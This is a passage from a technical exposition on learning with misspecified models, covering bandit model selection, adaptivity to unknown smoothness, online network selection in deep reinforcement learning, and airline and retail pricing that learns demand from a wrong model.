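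The better action always pays a positive amount, so its estimated slope is positive on data from context 1 and negative on data from context −4. Suppose the learner starts with a higher estimated slope for the better action than for the worse one. It then chooses the better action in context 1 and the worse one in context −4, where a higher slope means a lower prediction. Nearly all new data on the better action come from context 1, which keeps its estimated slope at about 0.41. If the learner starts with the opposite ranking, it chooses the better action only in context −4, and the estimated slope settles at about −0.12. Data spread evenly across the two contexts would give a slope of −0.09.

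Chance in the early rounds determines which of the two states the learner ends up in. In either state, it takes the worse action about half the time and loses 0.21 per round, as much as it would by choosing at random. A learner that ignored the context would soon find the better action.

Guo and Xu ran this learner 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each. The slope estimates formed two separate clusters. The weighted estimates were centred on the right value, but they did not follow a normal distribution, which standard confidence intervals require. This is because their precision depends on the state. About 5,000 rounds have context −4. In one state, the learner takes the better action in about 4,950 of them. In the other, it does so in only about 50, each of which gets a weight of 100. The estimates from all runs therefore mix precise and imprecise ones.

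In the 2025 version of their paper, Guo and Xu prove that the weighted estimates are approximately normal in long runs if the learner's action probabilities settle to a fixed policy and never fall below a fixed minimum. The revised version (2026) also allows the probabilities to shrink at a predictable rate, for example in proportion to 1/√t. In their simulations, including one calibrated to data from the mobile health study HeartSteps, the resulting confidence intervals were reliable.

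Whether the probabilities settle depends on the algorithm. UCB and Thompson sampling meet the condition if they ignore the context, keep exploring at a suitable minimum rate and have a single best action. Among learners that use the context, those whose probabilities change gradually with their predictions are safer than LinUCB, which switches completely when one action's score overtakes another's. Boltzmann exploration changes gradually because it makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(predicted reward / temperature). For predictions of 0.5 and 0.4, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 52% and 48%, while a temperature of 0.01 gives the first action more than 99.99%. Guo and Xu's guarantee requires a sufficiently high temperature, so the learner often takes actions with lower predicted rewards.

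For these contextual learners, Guo and Xu also keep the minimum probability fixed, so some regret remains in every round. With two actions whose means differ by 0.4, a minimum of 1% adds at least 0.004 regret per round, or 400 over 100,000 rounds. They consider this reasonable when the model may be wrong, because reducing exploration then does not ensure that the learner approaches the best policy, and it leaves researchers less data on the actions the learner avoids.

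## Choosing the model class while learning, and what that costs

In the examples so far, the designer chose the model class before the first round. A learner could instead start with several classes, from narrow to broad, and use its own results to learn which one it needs. This hurts performance more than it would in supervised learning, and for several problems researchers have worked out by how much, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

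### Rewards of unknown smoothness

Suppose an action is a number between 0 and 1, such as the setting of a dial. The learner can't try infinitely many settings, so it has to assume that settings close to the best one are nearly as good. If f(x) is the mean reward of setting x and x* is the best setting, the usual assumption, called Hölder smoothness, is

f(x*) − f(x) ≤ |x* − x|^a.

A setting 0.01 away from the best one loses at most 0.01 if the exponent a is 1, but it may lose 0.1 if a is 1/2. All distances are at most 1, so every function that meets the condition for a = 1 also meets it for a = 1/2. Assuming a = 1 therefore gives the narrower model.

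The simplest method cuts the interval into m equal cells and treats each cell as one action of an ordinary bandit. When the learner chooses a cell, it plays a random setting in it. Leaving out constants, its regret over T rounds is at most

T/m^a + √(mT).

The first term is the approximation error, which arises because even the best cell contains settings up to 1/m away from x*. The second is the estimation error of a bandit with m actions. The table shows both for a million rounds.

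| True exponent | 100 cells | 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 | 1,000 + 31,600 = 32,600 |
| a = 1/2 | 100,000 + 10,000 = 110,000 | 31,600 + 31,600 = 63,200 |

The two errors balance at 100 cells if a is 1 and at 1,000 cells if a is 1/2. Wrongly assuming a = 1 adds about 46,800 to the regret bound, while wrongly assuming a = 1/2 adds about 12,600.

### Why no learner can match both rates

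If the learner knows a, the best achievable regret is of order T^((a+1)/(2a+1)), which is 10,000 for a = 1 and 31,600 for a = 1/2. Locatelli and Carpentier (2018), in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits*, proved that no algorithm can achieve the best rate for every a without knowing it. Hadiji (2019), in *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits*, gives a slightly stronger version. If an algorithm's regret is at most B on all functions of some higher smoothness, its regret on some function with exponent a is at least of order

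T × B^(−a/(a+1)).

With B = 10,000 and a = 1/2, this is 46,400 instead of 31,600.

The proof uses reward functions with a low, smooth hill in the right half of the interval. The left half is either flat or contains one narrow spike, which rises twice as far above the flat part as the hill does. Suppose the spike is 0.046 high. A function with a = 1/2 can rise and fall by that much within a width of about 0.046², so the left half has room for about 464 such spikes, if we ignore constants. The learner has no information about which of the 464 places to check, and because of noise, it needs about 464 plays to check each one.

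Searching the whole left half therefore takes about 215,000 plays. If there is no spike, each of these plays adds about 0.046 to the regret, for a total of about 10,000. A learner that keeps its regret below 10,000 on the smooth function can't complete this search, so it would miss a spike in some part of the left half. If the spike is there, the learner's regret grows by about 0.046 per round, or 46,400 over a million rounds.

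A learner that knew the highest mean reward would avoid this problem, because it could tell that the hill was too low and keep looking. Locatelli and Carpentier proved that optimal adaptation is possible with such information. Adaptation is also possible if rewards are assumed to be "self-similar", which roughly means that a function rough at a fine scale also looks rough at a coarse one. The learner can then estimate a from a few widely spaced settings. *Nonparametric Bandits with Single-Index Rewards* (2025) uses this assumption for rewards that depend on a single combination of the context features, and confirms that adaptation without extra regret is impossible in general. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) had proved a similar impossibility for contextual problems, but only for some pairs of exponents.

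### The best compromises

Hadiji worked out every optimal compromise. The designer picks a number q between 1/2 and 1, and the regret then grows like T to the power of

max(q, 1 − qa/(a + 1)).

No algorithm can improve on this for one value of a without doing worse for another. The table gives the resulting regret for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Extremely smooth (very large a) | a = 1 | a = 1/2 |
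|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a | 1,000 | 10,000 | 31,600 |
| q = 1/2 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 100,000 |
| q = 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 46,400 |
| q = 3/4 | 31,600 | 31,600 | 31,600 |

A fixed grid of 100 cells also has regret of order 10,000 when a is 1, but of order 100,000 when a is 1/2. Choosing q = 2/3 cuts the regret for a = 1/2 by more than half without raising the regret for a = 1.

Hadiji's algorithm, MeDZO, achieves these compromises by using fewer and fewer cells. With q = 1/2 and a million rounds, it starts with 2,048 cells for 2,048 rounds. Each later period is twice as long as the one before and has half as many cells, so the estimation error is about the same in every period. Coarser cells would normally raise the approximation error. To prevent this, the learner gets one extra action for each earlier period, which repeats a randomly chosen play from that period. This action has the same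 average reward as the earlier period, so the learner can always fall back on what it achieved before.

The constants in the proof are so large that the regret bound exceeds the number of rounds even when there are a million rounds. Hadiji also tested MeDZO on three reward functions, with 300,000 rounds and 75 runs each, against two algorithms that need an assumed smoothness. MeDZO had reasonable regret without tuning, while the other two algorithms' regret depended on the assumed value. Surprisingly, the fixed-grid algorithm often did well when its grid had too few cells for the true smoothness, although its results varied widely between runs.

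### When only the final choice matters

Not knowing the smoothness barely increases the loss if the learner is judged only on the setting it recommends at the end. Hadiji describes a form of cross-validation for this case. With a million rounds, it runs 20 learners for 25,000 rounds each, using 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about a million cells. Each learner recommends a random setting from those it has played. The algorithm then plays each recommendation 25,000 times, enough to estimate its mean reward to within about 0.003, and picks the one with the highest average reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected loss of the final choice is of order 0.01 for a = 1 and 0.03 for a = 1/2, the same as if a were known.

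Locatelli (2021) points out in *On Adaptivity in Active Sequential Learning* that learners with too many cells explore too much, and learners with too few have no regret guarantee. Neither problem affects the final recommendation, because at least one of the 20 learners has a suitable number of cells. But all 20 get an equal share of the million rounds, so the unsuitable ones add to the regret for most of the run.

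### Feature sets of unknown size

The same difficulty arises when a designer doesn't know how many features a model needs. Suppose a news site has 1,000 features, ordered by how useful they are likely to be, and the first 10 may be enough. The models that use the first d features are nested, because each larger feature set contains the smaller ones. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, √(dT) is about 3,160 with 10 features and 31,600 with 1,000. The designer wants a learner whose regret depends on the number of features needed, not the number available.

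A learner can choose the model class while learning if it sees the rewards of all actions after each round. *Open Problem* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2020) reports a regret bound of order √(T(log N + log m)) over T rounds for the m-th class in a nested sequence, where N is the number of policies in that class. Not knowing the right class adds only the log m term inside the square root, which is about 2.3 for the tenth class.

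A bandit learner sees one reward per round, so it can't train and score all the classes on the same data. If it gives each class its own rounds, the scores depend on how much each class has learned and on which class is right. In the earlier comparison of a wrong class with 2 weights and a correct one with 50, the wrong class had the lower total regret for the first 80,000 rounds. The learner would need to run the larger class for a long time to see its advantage, which adds regret if the smaller one is right.

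### Testing whether more features would help

In *Model selection for contextual bandits*, Foster and colleagues avoid training the broad model just to find out whether it is necessary. Their algorithm works in three steps:

1. The learner starts with the smallest feature set and runs an ordinary contextual bandit algorithm on it, but takes random actions in a small share of the rounds.
2. It uses the random rounds to estimate how much more accurate the predictions could be with each larger set.
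3. If the improvement for a larger set clearly exceeds the margin of error, the learner switches to that set and repeats the process.

The second step works because the learner can estimate the size of an improvement long before the weights themselves. In a simplified case, the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. If a round has features x and reward y, the product yx averages θ, the vector of true weights. For two different rounds, the inner product of y₁x₁ and y₂x₂ therefore averages |θ|², which is the part of the rewards' variance that the features explain. A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, but n rounds contain about n²/2 pairs. If d features explain nothing, the average over all pairs is typically within about √d/n of zero. With 10,000 features and 1,000 rounds, this is 0.1, whereas fitting 10,000 weights would take more than 10,000 rounds.

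If d is the number of features in the smallest sufficient set, the regret is of order T^(2/3) d^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. For a million rounds, this is 21,500 with 10 features and 100,000 with 1,000, compared with 3,160 and 31,600 for a learner that knows the right set. A second bound, T^(3/4) + √(dT), lowers the 1,000-feature figure to 63,200 and has the best possible order for any larger number of features. These were the first such guarantees for contextual bandits that are useful for every d. They require one of the sets to be sufficient, contexts to come from a fixed distribution, and the features to vary enough for the learner to tell their effects apart.

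### Corralling

Corralling, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no such test. A master algorithm treats complete learning algorithms, called base learners, as its actions. Each base learner could use a different feature set. The version in Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, has four steps per round:

1. The master draws a base learner at random, according to its current probabilities.
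2. That base learner picks the action.
3. The base learner divides the resulting loss by the probability with which the master drew it, as in Exp3, and updates its model.
4. The master updates its probabilities. If a base learner's probability has reached a new low, the master also gives that learner a credit.

The credit is necessary because a base learner that the master rarely chooses learns slowly. If the master chooses it in one round out of 100, its loss estimates can be 100 times as large as the true losses, and its regret bound grows by a factor of √100 = 10. Without the credit, the master would choose a good base learner that started badly less and less often, so it would look even worse and never recover.

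Suppose a base learner with d features would have regret of order √(dT) if it ran alone. With M base learners, the combined regret is then of order

max(C, d/C) × √(MT),

where the designer chooses C in advance. The table leaves out the factor √M.

| One million rounds | 10 features are enough | 1,000 features are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Right base learner alone | 3,160 | 31,600 |
| Corralling, C = 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
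| Corralling, C = 3.16 | 3,160 | 316,000 |
| Corralling, C = 31.6 | 31,600 | 31,600 |

The designer must again decide in advance which case to favour. Choosing C = 1 corresponds to the d√T guarantee that Pacchiano and colleagues proved in 2020 for linear models with finitely many actions. Their bound for infinitely many actions is d²√T.

The advantage of corralling is that it requires few assumptions. The base learners don't have to use nested classes or even the same actions, and the guarantee holds even when an opponent chooses the rewards and contexts. Foster, Gentile and colleagues use a meta-algorithm of this kind when the misspecification level is unknown.

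### Regret balancing

Regret balancing, as described in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (Afshar and Pacchiano, 2025), uses the base learners' own regret bounds to decide which of them to drop. The algorithm gives each round to the base learner with the smallest regret bound for the rounds it has played so far. After each round, it tests a base learner's bound by adding the bound per round played to that learner's average reward. The sum is the highest average reward that any policy could achieve if the bound were true. If another base learner's average reward is clearly higher than this, allowing for noise, the bound is false and the algorithm drops the learner that the bound belongs to.

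For example, suppose a narrow learner has a regret bound of 2√n after n rounds and a broad learner has a bound of 10√n. Keeping the bounds equal requires giving the narrow learner 25 times as many rounds. After 26,000 rounds in total, the narrow learner has had 25,000 and the broad learner 1,000, and both bounds are about 316. If the narrow learner has earned 0.50 per round, its bound implies that no policy can earn more than about 0.513 per round. But if the broad learner has earned 0.60 per round, the narrow learner's model must be wrong.

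Choosing the model class while learning can add a lot of regret when the narrow model is wrong by too little for the test to detect. Over a million rounds, the narrow learner is used for about 961,500 and the broad learner for 38,500. Their regret bounds per round are 0.002 and 0.051, so the narrow learner can lose up to 0.053 per round without failing the test, or 51,000 in total. Adding the broad learner's regret brings the total to about 53,000, compared with at most 10,000 for the broad learner alone. If the narrow model is right, the bound on total regret is about 3,900, compared with 2,000 for the narrow learner alone.

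A larger error leads to less regret in the long run. If the narrow learner loses 0.1 in every round, the algorithm drops it after using it for at most about 270,000 rounds, so the regret from those rounds stops growing at about 27,000. For linear models, Marinov and Zimmert cite a guarantee by Pacchiano and colleagues of order d√T + d⁴/Δ, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest loss per round of any base learner with a wrong model. The second term doesn't grow with T, but it is 100,000 when d = 10 and Δ = 0.1.

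### The open problem of 2020 and its answer

None of these guarantees matches what a learner could achieve if it knew the right class. In 2020, Foster and colleagues asked whether any algorithm could come close, and offered 300 dollars for the first solution. Their question concerns nested classes of policies, where the m-th class contains N policies and is the smallest one that contains the best policy. They asked for regret of order

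T^α × (log N)^(1−α)

for some α of at least 1/2 and less than 1, apart from factors that depend on the number of actions, the number of classes and the double logarithm of the largest class's size.

With α = 1/2, this is the usual regret for a known class. The weaker versions are still useful because the two exponents add up to one, so the regret grows more slowly than T whenever the class is small enough to learn at all. For instance, if log N is 10,000 and T is a million, a learner that knows the class has regret of order 100,000, and α = 3/4 would give 316,000. A bound of √T · log N is easy to achieve, but it would be ten million, which is ten times the highest possible regret.

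A 2015 result by Lattimore gave reason to doubt that such an algorithm existed. He proved that if a learner with K actions keeps its regret against one favoured action to order √T, its regret against some other action must be of order K√T. With 100 actions and a million rounds, a regret of about 1,000 against the favoured action means a regret of about 100,000 against another. If the learner treats all actions equally, its regret is about 10,000 against each. But Foster and colleagues noted that this result does not settle whether such an algorithm exists in the contextual setting, because the guarantee there may depend on the total number of actions.

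Marinov and Zimmert proved that the answer is no, even if contexts and rewards come from a fixed distribution and one of the classes contains the true reward function. Their proof uses three actions. In each round, one of the first two gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, while the third always gives slightly more than 0.5. The narrow class contains only the policy of always taking the third action. The broad class also contains k policies that use the context to choose between the first two. Either all k policies choose the action with reward 1 half the time, or one of them chooses it often enough to get more reward than the third action gives.

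Let Δ be the size of these differences, again without constants. If the learner takes the third action, it finds out nothing about the k policies. If it takes the first or the second, it sees how every policy would have done in that round, but it loses about Δ if all of them are useless. Some of k useless policies will look good by luck, so a good one doesn't stand out until the learner has taken one of the first two actions in about (log k)/Δ² rounds. Marinov and Zimmert's main new step was to show that the learner needs about this many such rounds even to find out whether a good policy exists.

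Suppose log k is 100, Δ is 0.1 and T is a million. The search takes 10,000 rounds and adds 1,000 to the regret if all k policies are useless. A learner that keeps its regret against the third action clearly below 1,000 can't complete the search. If one of the policies is good, that learner loses about 0.1 per round, or 100,000 in total. A learner that used the broad class would have a regret of about 10,000.

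In general, if regret on the narrow class is at most of order C√T, regret on the broad class is at least of order max(C, log N/C) × √T. This lower bound matches corralling's guarantee except in its dependence on the numbers of actions and classes, so corralling can't be much improved in the worst case. For fixed distributions, Marinov and Zimmert proved the full trade-off only for algorithms that choose a policy before looking at the context, but they also proved that no algorithm can achieve the regret that the open problem asked for.

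Zhu proved that in linear bandits, too, not knowing the right class multiplies the regret by a power of the problem's size. In supervised learning, the penalty is only logarithmic. Zhu also found that a learner that only has to identify the best action can adapt to an unknown class with a modest penalty, as it can to unknown smoothness.

The negative answer also applies to changing environments. A designer who expects the best action to change S times can use the class of all policies that switch actions up to S times, so not knowing S is another case of not knowing the right class. If the timing of the changes doesn't depend on what the learner does, an algorithm can adapt to S with little or moderate loss in performance. But an opponent who watches the learner can change the best action as soon as the learner has tried the alternatives often enough to find it. Marinov and Zimmert proved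 that no algorithm can adapt to S against such an opponent, even if the learner is told each time a change occurs.

### When choosing the class is nearly free

The example with three actions is difficult because the learner can take the third action forever without seeing any evidence against the narrow class. Model selection adds much less regret when the actions the learner would take anyway reveal that a model is wrong. *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* (2021) answers the open problem positively for α = 1/2 under one additional assumption. The regret bound grows only by a factor of log log T, which is about 2.6 for a million rounds, and a logarithmic dependence on the number of classes.

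The same work applies the estimator of Foster and colleagues to nested linear models with sufficiently varied features, and concludes that selecting the model also adds negligible regret in this setting. This is a large improvement on the earlier regret bound of T^(2/3) d^(1/3). The condition on the features makes sense because a model that omits a relevant feature makes visible errors when the features take many different combinations of values.

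Selection is also easier when every relevant feature has a substantial effect. Marinov and Zimmert mention a 2021 algorithm whose regret is of order √(dT) plus a fixed term of D²/w^4.65, where D is the number of available features and w is the smallest nonzero weight. The fixed term becomes negligible in the long run, but it can be too large for the guarantee to help much in practice. If D is 100 and w is 0.5, the term is about 250,000. If w is 0.1, it is about 450 million, and the guarantee is useless in a run of a million rounds.

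### Choosing a neural network during training

In December 2025, Afshar and Pacchiano tested online selection in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network chooses the actions or predicts their value. The network's architecture determines which functions it can represent, so choosing an architecture means choosing a model class. Such learners usually have no reliable regret bounds, which rules out the version of regret balancing described above.

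They used a method by Dann and colleagues, called D³RB, that estimates the bounds from results. It assumes that each base learner's regret after n episodes is at most c√n and starts with a small value of c for all of them. It gives each episode to the base learner with the smallest c√n. If the rewards contradict a base learner's bound, the method doubles its c, so that learner gets fewer episodes but stays in the competition. With M base learners, the regret is of order

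cM√T + c²√(MT),

where c now belongs to the best base learner. If M is 3, c is 10 and T is a million, this is about 203,000, compared with 10,000 for the best base learner alone. The c² in the second term is the same kind of penalty as in corralling.

The first experiment used four Atari video games and DQN, an algorithm that predicts the long-run reward of each action. The three base learners used different networks. The first network had about as many parameters as the second but only one convolutional layer (a layer that detects local patterns in an image). The third had as many layers as the second but fewer parameters. When each network was trained alone, the second did best and the third failed in nearly all the games. The table shows how D³RB divided the episodes among the learners.

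| Game | First network | Second network (best alone) | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| MsPacman | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Asterix | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Pong | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Averaged over three runs, the combined learner earned about the same rewards as the second network trained alone. But it used between 42% and 59% of its episodes for the other two networks, and in MsPacman it gave the second network hardly more episodes than the first. Afshar and Pacchiano prove that, up to constant factors, each base learner's share of episodes is proportional to 1/c², where c is its regret coefficient. A network with twice the regret coefficient of another therefore still gets about a quarter as many episodes, however long training lasts.

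A second experiment compared six selection methods on three simulated robot tasks. The base learners were five copies of PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps, with step sizes from 0.01 down to 0.000001. D³RB and a close variant did best. UCB was ahead at first, but it kept using a step size that worked well early in training after others had become better. UCB assumes that each action has a fixed mean reward, which is false when the actions are learners that improve with practice. Regret balancing with theoretical bounds did far worse than D³RB, probably because those bounds don't describe how neural networks learn. These results come from only three runs per method, so small differences mean little.

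The same approach can protect against unlucky starting values, which often make deep reinforcement learning fail. If each run independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance that four identical copies all fail is 0.8%, so selecting among them during training gives a regret guarantee that holds with about 99% probability. But the guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of base learners, which Afshar and Pacchiano consider the main obstacle to selecting among large numbers of models.

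## A seller who learns demand from a wrong model

Sellers usually learn about demand from their own sales, which depend on the prices they set and the products they make available. A seller who misunderstands its customers can therefore produce misleading data, as the linear learner did in the step example. A common model of airline demand can lead a seller to the worst possible decision, but a seller using an equally false model of how demand depends on price can still reach the best one.

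### Airline seats and the spiral-down effect

Suppose an airline sells identical seats at two fares. It stops selling low-fare tickets when the number of remaining seats falls to a set number, called the protection level, and keeps those seats for high-fare customers. Under Littlewood's rule (1972), a standard way to set this level, the airline protects one more seat if the high fare times the probability of selling that seat at the high fare exceeds the low fare. With fares of $400 and $100, the airline protects seats until this probability falls to 25%, so the protection level is the 75th percentile of high-fare demand.

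The rule is correct if each customer wants only one of the two fares and low-fare customers book first. But some customers who would pay the high fare buy the low fare when it is available. If the airline ignores this, it counts them as low-fare demand whenever low-fare seats are open. Recorded high-fare demand falls, so the airline protects fewer seats on the next flight, and more of these customers buy the low fare. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this process, which some practitioners already knew from experience.

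*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) gives an example with invented numbers. A plane has 60 seats, and each flight has 50 customers, who would all pay 400 dollars but will pay 100 if that fare is available. The airline starts with the best protection level, 60, and after each flight resets it to the 75th percentile of all the high-fare demand it has recorded.

| Flight | Protected seats | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue (dollars) |
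|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

After the first flight, the airline has recorded a demand of 50 and protects 50 seats. That leaves ten cheap seats, which go to customers who would have paid 400 dollars, so recorded demand drops to 40. After flight 4, three of the four recorded numbers are 40, and the airline lowers the protection level to 40. Each later drop takes longer because the airline has more old data. Revenue reaches its minimum after 256 flights, which is less than nine months for a daily flight and almost five years for a weekly one.

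In the end, the airline correctly predicts that nobody will buy a high-fare ticket, so comparing its forecasts with its sales would not reveal the mistake.

As Eijken reports, Cooper and colleagues proved that when all customers are flexible and there are fewer of them than seats, the protection level never rises and reaches zero after a finite number of flights. If there are more customers than seats, the same wrong model can lead to the best decision. With 70 customers and 30 protected seats, 30 customers buy cheap tickets and the other 40 ask for high-fare ones. If the airline also counts the customers it turns away, it records demand above the protection level, so the level rises until every seat sells at the high fare. If it counts only sales, it records 30 and the level stays the same.

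The ratio of the fares can also determine whether the protection level spirals up or down. In one model, recorded demand is normally distributed around the current protection level with a known standard deviation, and the airline estimates the mean from all past flights. The protection level then falls without limit if the low fare is more than half the high fare, and rises without limit if it is less than half. With a standard deviation of 10 and a low fare at 70% of the high fare, the level is expected to fall by 5.2/k seats after the k-th flight, for a total of 27 seats over 100 flights and 39 over 1,000. The model is unrealistic because it allows negative demand, but it shows that a spiral can occur even when the initial forecast is correct.

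Updating a wrong model can do more harm than leaving it alone. An earlier abstract with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), describes a plane with 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers want only the low fare, 50 want only the high fare and 50 are flexible. The airline believes that 75 want only the low fare and 75 want only the high fare. If it never updated this belief, it would protect 70 seats for the high fare and earn about 91 per flight, compared with about 96.5 at the best protection level of 95. In ten simulated runs, the airline started with a protection level of 100 and learned from its sales. The level fell towards zero, where revenue is 70 per flight.

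An obvious remedy is a model in which some customers switch to the high fare when cheap seats run out. In Eijken's simulation, a version of the rule with this feature reduced the spiral but did not eliminate it.

### A wrong straight line that finds the best price

A shop that sets a single price can succeed with a model that is just as wrong. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, studied a seller who assumes that demand falls in a straight line, α − βp at price p, while the true demand curve can have many other shapes. The seller repeats three steps:

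1. It charges its current best price for some time, and then a slightly different price for equally long.
2. It fits α and β to past sales by least squares.
3. It moves to the price α/(2β), which would maximize revenue if the line were correct.

Suppose that 100e^(−p/10) customers buy at price p. This demand curve is far from straight, and revenue is highest at a price of 10. If we ignore noise and the seller fits a straight line to only the latest two prices, the line is tangent to the curve at the current price. At a price of 4, the seller has 67 customers and loses about 6.7 for each unit increase in price. The line therefore predicts that nobody will buy at 14, although 25 customers would. Revenue on a straight demand line peaks at half the price where demand reaches zero, so the seller charges 7 next, then 8.5, then 9.25, and the distance from the best price halves each time.

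This works because the level and slope of the demand curve at the current price determine whether a higher price would bring in more revenue. Let λ(p) be true demand, λ′(p) its slope and r(p) = pλ(p) the revenue. The line through the curve at p gives the next price as

p + r′(p) / (2|λ′(p)|).

The price rises if revenue is increasing at p, falls if it is decreasing, and stays the same only if r′(p) is zero. This holds even if the line is badly wrong at other prices. A seller who instead fitted one line to prices spread evenly from 0 to 30 would choose 13.2 and permanently lose about 4% of the possible revenue.

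Besbes and Zeevi proved that the price converges to the best one under fairly general conditions. The demand curve must be smooth, decreasing and unchanging over time, and revenue must have a single highest point within the permitted range of prices. They also proved that revenue accumulates at close to the best possible rate, so knowing the true type of demand curve would help only a little in the long run.

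The seller has to keep varying its price because it can't estimate the slope of demand from sales at a single price. In a simple version of the policy, the seller uses two prices in period t that differ by t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 when t is 10,000. Near the best price, a small deviation loses revenue roughly in proportion to its square, so the total revenue lost to these trials over T periods is on the order of √T.

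The model also needs enough free parameters to match both the level and the slope of demand. If the seller assumes that β is 1 and fits only α, its price settles where p equals λ(p). In the example, that price is about 17.5, and revenue there is 17% below the maximum. Besbes and Zeevi show that with such a one-parameter model, prices may instead oscillate forever. A seller who sees this could wrongly conclude that the market keeps changing.

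The airline's model treats high-fare demand as independent of the protection level, so it has no parameter, equivalent to a slope, for how demand changes with that level. In the example with 60 seats, raising protection from 50 to 60 increases revenue from $17,000 to $20,000. The airline would discover this if it alternated between the two levels and compared revenue. But Littlewood's rule uses only the recorded demand, which would be 40 on some flights and 50 on others, and the airline would treat the difference as random variation. More data near the current protection level can't correct the model, because the parameter would still be missing.

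### A seller who knows only the range of valuations

A seller can avoid assumptions about the shape of demand, but if it has no chance to learn, it can guarantee less revenue. Eren and Maglaras (2008), in *Monopoly Pricing with Limited Demand Information*, consider a seller who knows only the lowest and highest amounts that customers might be willing to pay. They compare this seller's revenue with that of a seller who knows the demand curve and charges the best fixed price. The guarantee is the lowest ratio of the first revenue to the second over all possible demand curves.

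If valuations lie between 1 and 100, only a fixed price of 1 is certain to sell, but it earns only 1% of the possible revenue if every customer would pay 100. The seller does better by dividing the season among many prices, a practice called price skimming. This is mathematically the same as picking the price at random.

Suppose all valuations are 1, 10 or 100. The best policy charges 1 for 35.7% of the season and 10 and 100 for 32.1% each. If every customer would pay 100, they buy at all three prices, and the seller earns 0.357 + 3.21 + 32.1 = 35.7 per customer. If every customer would pay 10, the seller earns 3.57, and if every customer would pay 1, it earns 0.357. Each time, the ratio of the seller's revenue to the highest possible revenue is 35.7%. Eren and Maglaras proved that markets in which all customers have the same valuation are the worst case, so no demand curve over these valuations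 gives a lower ratio.

For possible prices p₁ to p_K, their formula for the guarantee is

1 / (K − p₁/p₂ − p₂/p₃ − … − p_(K−1)/p_K).

With whole-number prices from 1 to 100, this is 19.3%. As the gaps between prices shrink, the denominator approaches 1 + ln(high/low), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the guarantee approaches

1 / (1 + ln(high/low)).

For valuations between 1 and 100, the guarantee is 1/(1 + ln 100) = 1/5.605, or 17.8%. The table shows how the guarantee depends on the range of valuations.

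| Valuations lie between | Guaranteed share of the best revenue |
|---|---|
| 50 and 100 | 59% |
| 10 and 100 | 30% |
| 1 and 100 | 18% |
| 1 and 1,000 | 13% |

The policy usually earns more than its guarantee, but it can be far from optimal. If valuations are spread evenly between 1 and 100, it earns about 36% of the best revenue, while a seller who charges 50 earns all of it. But if every customer's valuation were 49, that seller would earn nothing.

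These large losses depend on the seller being unable to learn. Eren and Maglaras found that sales data from even a few prices improve the guarantee considerably, because sales at each price show how many customers have valuations above it. A seller who can test any number of prices can try them during a learning period and charge the best one for the rest of the season. Their model has no random variation in sales, so a real seller would need to test each price for longer.

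The same approach can replace the airline's forecasts. *Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* derives the best fixed limits on cheap tickets for an airline that knows only an upper and a lower bound on demand for each fare. *On Policies for Single-Leg Revenue Management with Limited Demand Information* considers a seller with limited stock, where customers who would have paid more may buy at the low prices. A randomized form of price skimming still matches the best guarantee possible when the seller can instead accept or reject customers by fare class.

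### A Bayesian seller who has ruled out the truth

A seller can consider several demand models and learn which is most plausible, which is a middle ground between assuming a fixed type of demand curve and assuming nothing. A Bayesian seller gives each model a probability and updates it after every sale. If the true model starts with a probability of zero, it stays there. Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a wrong demand model can then cycle between prices forever.

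Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out when such cycles arise under Thompson sampling. Their seller considers two demand models. In each round, the seller picks one at random according to the models' current probabilities and charges the price that would be optimal if that model were correct.

Suppose demand is 12 − p in the seller's optimistic model and 8 − p in the pessimistic one. Revenue is highest at a price of 6 under the optimistic model and at a price of 4 under the pessimistic one. The optimistic model predicts sales of 8 at a price of 4 and 6 at a price of 6, while the pessimistic model predicts sales of 4 and 2 at those prices. Actual sales vary randomly with a variance of 1, which the seller knows. The table shows what happens under four possible true demand curves, all of which the seller has ruled out. The last column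 compares the seller's revenue with that of the better of the two prices.

| True demand | Average sales at 4 | Average sales at 6 | Long-run price | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4 or 6, depending on chance | 5 or 0 |
| 15 − 2p | 7 | 3 | switches forever | 5 |
| 9 − 0.5p | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 17 − 2p | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

On the first demand curve, each model's recommended price produces data that support the model. At a price of 6, average sales of 4.5 are closer to the optimistic prediction of 6 than to the pessimistic prediction of 2. At a price of 4, average sales of 5.5 are closer to the pessimistic prediction. Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming and prove that the seller eventually settles on one of the models. Early random variation in sales helps determine which one. If the seller starts with equal probabilities, it has a 50% chance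 of settling on a price of 4 and losing 5 per round.

The second demand curve is self-defeating, because each model's recommended price produces data that support the other model. For these two models, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the optimistic one changes in each round by

4 × (sales − average of the two predictions).

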